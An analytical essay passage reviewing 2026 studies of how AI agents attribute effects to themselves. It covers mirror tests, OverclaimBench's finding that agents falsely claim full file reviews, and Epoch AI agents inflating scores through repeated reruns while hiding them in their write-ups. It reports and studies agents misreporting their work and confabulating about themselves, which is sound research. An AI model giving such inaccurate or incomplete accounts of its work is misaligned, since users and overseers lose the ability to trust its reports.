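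The researchers also asked a model whether somebody else had written the start of its answer. In one case, the prompt asked it to think of a food, and they inserted "Haggis is" as the opening. Across five such topics, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that the opening wasn't its own. They then replaced its stored representation of the question with the one from a prompt that asked about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. This suggests that the model compares the text with what it had planned to write.

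The part of this replacement involving the surprise signal did not change the model's verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. A model's claims about authorship therefore seem to come from a different mechanism than the change in its confidence. The experiments used older models and simple prompts. Nobody yet knows how this recognition works in an agent's log, where the model's own words alternate with files and tool output.

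### Agents in front of a mirror

An agent with a body gets more direct evidence of its own effects, because the body moves when the agent acts. Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR on the Wall*, placed agents built on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in a simulated room with coloured cubes. Each agent had to choose the cube that matched its own body, but it could see its body only in an unlabelled mirror. The table gives the success rates:

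| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement about its colour | Other agents in the room | Partly hidden mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 52% | 14% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 14% | 43% | 67% | 14% |
| Gemma4 31B | 57% | 5% | 33% | 38% | 10% |
| Gemma4 26B | 57% | 10% | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| GPT 5.1 | 52% | 19% | 52% | 38% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 38% | 71% | 19% |
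| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 10% | 33% | 38% | 19% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10% | 0% | 24% | 33% | 0% |

In the last column, the agent named its colour instead of choosing a cube. The percentages are consistent with 21 attempts per cell, so small differences mean little.

Every model did worse without the mirror, which is good evidence that the stronger ones used it, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro the difference seems to be a single attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose correctly in 52% of attempts without a mirror, when nothing in view showed its colour. That is high for guessing among several colours, so the room or the instructions may have contained an unintended clue.

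Without the mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour for itself in every attempt and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 95%, although they could have answered "unknown". Ziliotto and colleagues call this confabulation. This behaviour shows that an agent can make a fluent claim about itself without evidence, but it is not evidence that the agent intends to deceive. Agents also sometimes failed to act on correct claims. When the instructions contained a false statement about its colour, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right colour at some point in 95% of attempts but chose the right cube in only 33%.

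The test with other agents in the room comes closest to testing whether an agent can identify its own effects. An agent could turn left and see which reflection turns with it. But the score depends only on whether it chose the right cube, and some of the other agents could have the same colour, so an agent that mistook one of them for itself might still succeed. A stricter version would give every body a different colour and check whether the agent made a test movement before it decided. Even then, passing would show only that the agent recognises an immediate effect on its body, which is much easier than working out whether its changes made a website faster.

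### Checking reports against the log

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) directly test agents' claims about their own actions. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: a security audit, a check of a company's cloud set-up, a decision on whether to release some payment software, a review of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team. In each task, they ask the agent to review a large set of files, write a one-page brief and describe the scope of its review. Each task has between 100 and 519 scored files, and all the files fit into every leading model's context at once.

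The scoring works as follows:

1. For each file, a program finds the lines that appear in no other file.
2. If at least one of these lines appears in the output of the agent's tools, the file counts as touched. Lines that a helper agent reads count too.
3. If the agent missed any file, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) compares the agent's report with the list of missed files. It decides whether the report admits the gap, leaves it out or falsely claims a full review.
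4. The same model checks whether the report mentions defects that the researchers planted in the files, such as a backup job that reports success while failing.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs, and 67.9% of the runs were incomplete. Of the incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading, which means that the report either claimed a full review or left out the gap:

| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
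|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left out the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 did not mention the gap in 54 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 8, while Claude Opus 5 made 36 such false claims and never simply omitted the gap.

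The false claims are the firmest result because they directly conflict with the log. Omissions are harder to judge because a short brief can't list everything the agent didn't read, although the prompt included a question about scope. Explicit false claims alone appear in 52.8% of incomplete runs. The rule for counting a file as touched is lenient. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

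Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that touched every file. The obvious cause of the misses is unread files, not the false claims. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

Agents missed the most defects in runs where they admitted the gap. Many of these runs came from the proof review, where defects were hard to find, and the 1.8 may also partly reflect such differences between tasks. A false claim is therefore not a sign of the worst reviews, but it does harm because a user who believes it has no reason to check again.

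A second experiment, with 1,200 runs of six models, either required or prohibited delegation to helper agents. Requiring it reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the misleading share of those reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that helpers improve coverage but not honesty. However, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, or from 46% of runs without helpers to about 31% of runs with them. The rise among incomplete reviews may be partly a selection effect. If helpers mainly completed reviews in which the agent would otherwise have admitted a gap, the misleading share of the remaining incomplete reviews would rise even if no agent had become less honest.

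These rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general, because they come from only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which could bias the comparison against that model or its developer.

### Error or deception

OverclaimBench deliberately doesn't measure intent, so its 80.4% figure is not a rate of lying. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false reports, neither of which requires an agent that plans to deceive. A grader who sees only the final report may reward a convincing summary more than an honest admission of a gap. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished them and never learned the difference between finishing a task and saying they had.

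Some failures look more like misreading. The researchers gave a model a single file with a faulty proof. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It may have recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected, though the researchers treat this as one interpretation.

OpenAI blamed earlier false claims by its model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, but we don't know how often they would have misled users without such training.

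Researchers could narrow down the cause of a false report by copying the agent just before it writes the report and asking the copy which files it hasn't opened. If the copy gave a correct list and the original still claimed a full review, forgetting would be an unlikely explanation. To show intent, they would also need evidence that the agent made the claim to make the user believe it.

### Sharing credit and blame

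In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared how humans and model agents judge how much of a result they caused, which OverclaimBench doesn't measure. They used a two-player game in which each player picks one of nine locations. Locations further out have a larger reward but a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair goes to the midpoint of the two choices and shares the result. Each player then divides the credit for a reward, or the blame for an attack, between the two of them on a scale from 0 to 1.

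Both the 764 humans and the 800 agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. The difference was 0.081 for the humans and 0.031 for the agents, which all ran on Llama-3.3-70B with assigned attitudes to risk.

Players also took more responsibility when they had made the bolder choice, but here the increase was larger after an attack for humans and after a reward for agents. For each step by which a human was bolder than their partner, their share of responsibility rose by 0.042 after a reward and by 0.066 after an attack. For agents, the figures were 0.049 and 0.036. A human who was four steps bolder would therefore take about 0.26 more of the blame for an attack, and an agent about 0.14 more.

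The study compares the agents' judgments with human judgments, not with the true effect of each choice, so the smaller bias doesn't show that the agents' judgments are accurate. The true effect depends on the baseline. Suppose a bold player picks location 7 and the other player picks 3, so they go to location 5, where the risk of attack is 40%. If the bold player had also picked 3, the risk would have been 20%. Relative to that baseline, the bold choice added 20 percentage points. The scale also makes the players divide the whole outcome between them, with no share for luck, unlike the decomposition into skill and luck.

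An agent's answers also revealed little about how it played. Humans who gave their partner's results more weight in their choices showed less bias in sharing credit. Among agents, this relationship was weaker and disappeared once the analysis accounted for the distance between the partners' choices. The study tested only one model with assigned attitudes, so it is weak evidence about agents in general, and the agents' bias could come from imitating human text.

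### Research results that owe something to luck

A claim that a new method improved a result is a claim about impact, and machine-learning researchers can check it simply by running the training again without the method. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that they hadn't seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and a strong existing method to beat.

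Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both write-ups nevertheless implied success.

The scores were too high because the agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Suppose a method does nothing, and the scores of its runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. An agent that reports this run attributes a chance gain to its method. Rerunning the old method ten times and comparing the two methods' averages would remove the error.

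This case is closer to deception than anything in OverclaimBench. The transcripts show that both agents recognised the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Yet its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye still don't decide whether the agents were cheating intentionally, confused or behaving incoherently.

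The write-ups also described the new mechanisms, which did little, in detail and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. A later model, Fable 5.1, presented one change as its main innovation when that change had contributed little to its score. An agent can therefore achieve a real score and explain it wrongly. All of this evidence comes from a single research problem, so it shows that such errors can happen but doesn't show how often they do.

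### How much AI contributes to AI research

The same question about impact arises for a whole company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses them in its own research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much of this work AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI do each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale from no AI to full autonomy.

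By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

Models from the same family did both the investigating and the rating. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate actions more favorably when the actions are presented as their own. The ratings here were of the level of automation, not quality, so that finding doesn't show that 26% is too high, but it is a reason to have people rate a sample of the same tasks.

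A more basic limitation is that the index describes who leads the work, not how the research would have gone without Claude. If people had spent 26% of their time on these tasks and now spend none, while everything else stays the same, research would be 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower because people may still spend time supervising and some of the tasks may be ones nobody would have done by hand.

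METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares Anthropic's progress with a baseline in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and interviews. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

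The baseline is the company's own earlier pace, so the factor of two includes everything that changed after October 2025. METR therefore made a second, more tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI added about 0.8, and the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2. The 1.2 is a judgment, because there is no version of the company without AI's help to measure.

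Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. Faster researchers need more computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy more. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the power used for research, including experiments. It uses a model in which

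progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its computing power to match, the pace of progress doubles. With the old computing power, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.46, which is 46% of the increase. If the company had doubled its computing power first, the pace would have risen to 1.37, and AI would have added the remaining 0.63, or 63% of the increase. Credit therefore depends on the order of the changes, as it did for fetching a key and turning it.

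A third answer is that AI caused the whole increase, if the company bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster. In that case, neither change would have happened without AI. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the company would still have had the extra computing power without AI. This matters because someone who wants to slow progress by restricting computing power needs the estimate that treats computing power separately.

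Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's public estimate of its research speedup may have been too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic said in an August report that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report.

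Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them aren't a reliable alternative. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. In a later survey, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported the smallest gains from AI of any group it studied, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result.

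The 2025 experiment had a proper null action because its programmers also did some work without AI. In a follow-up, more and more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) judged the new data unreliable and thought these refusals probably made the measured benefit too small. A company that never works without AI has no record of how it performs without it. It could still give its newest model to randomly chosen teams. If the teams didn't share their results, this would measure the gain over the previous model, but not the contribution of AI as a whole.
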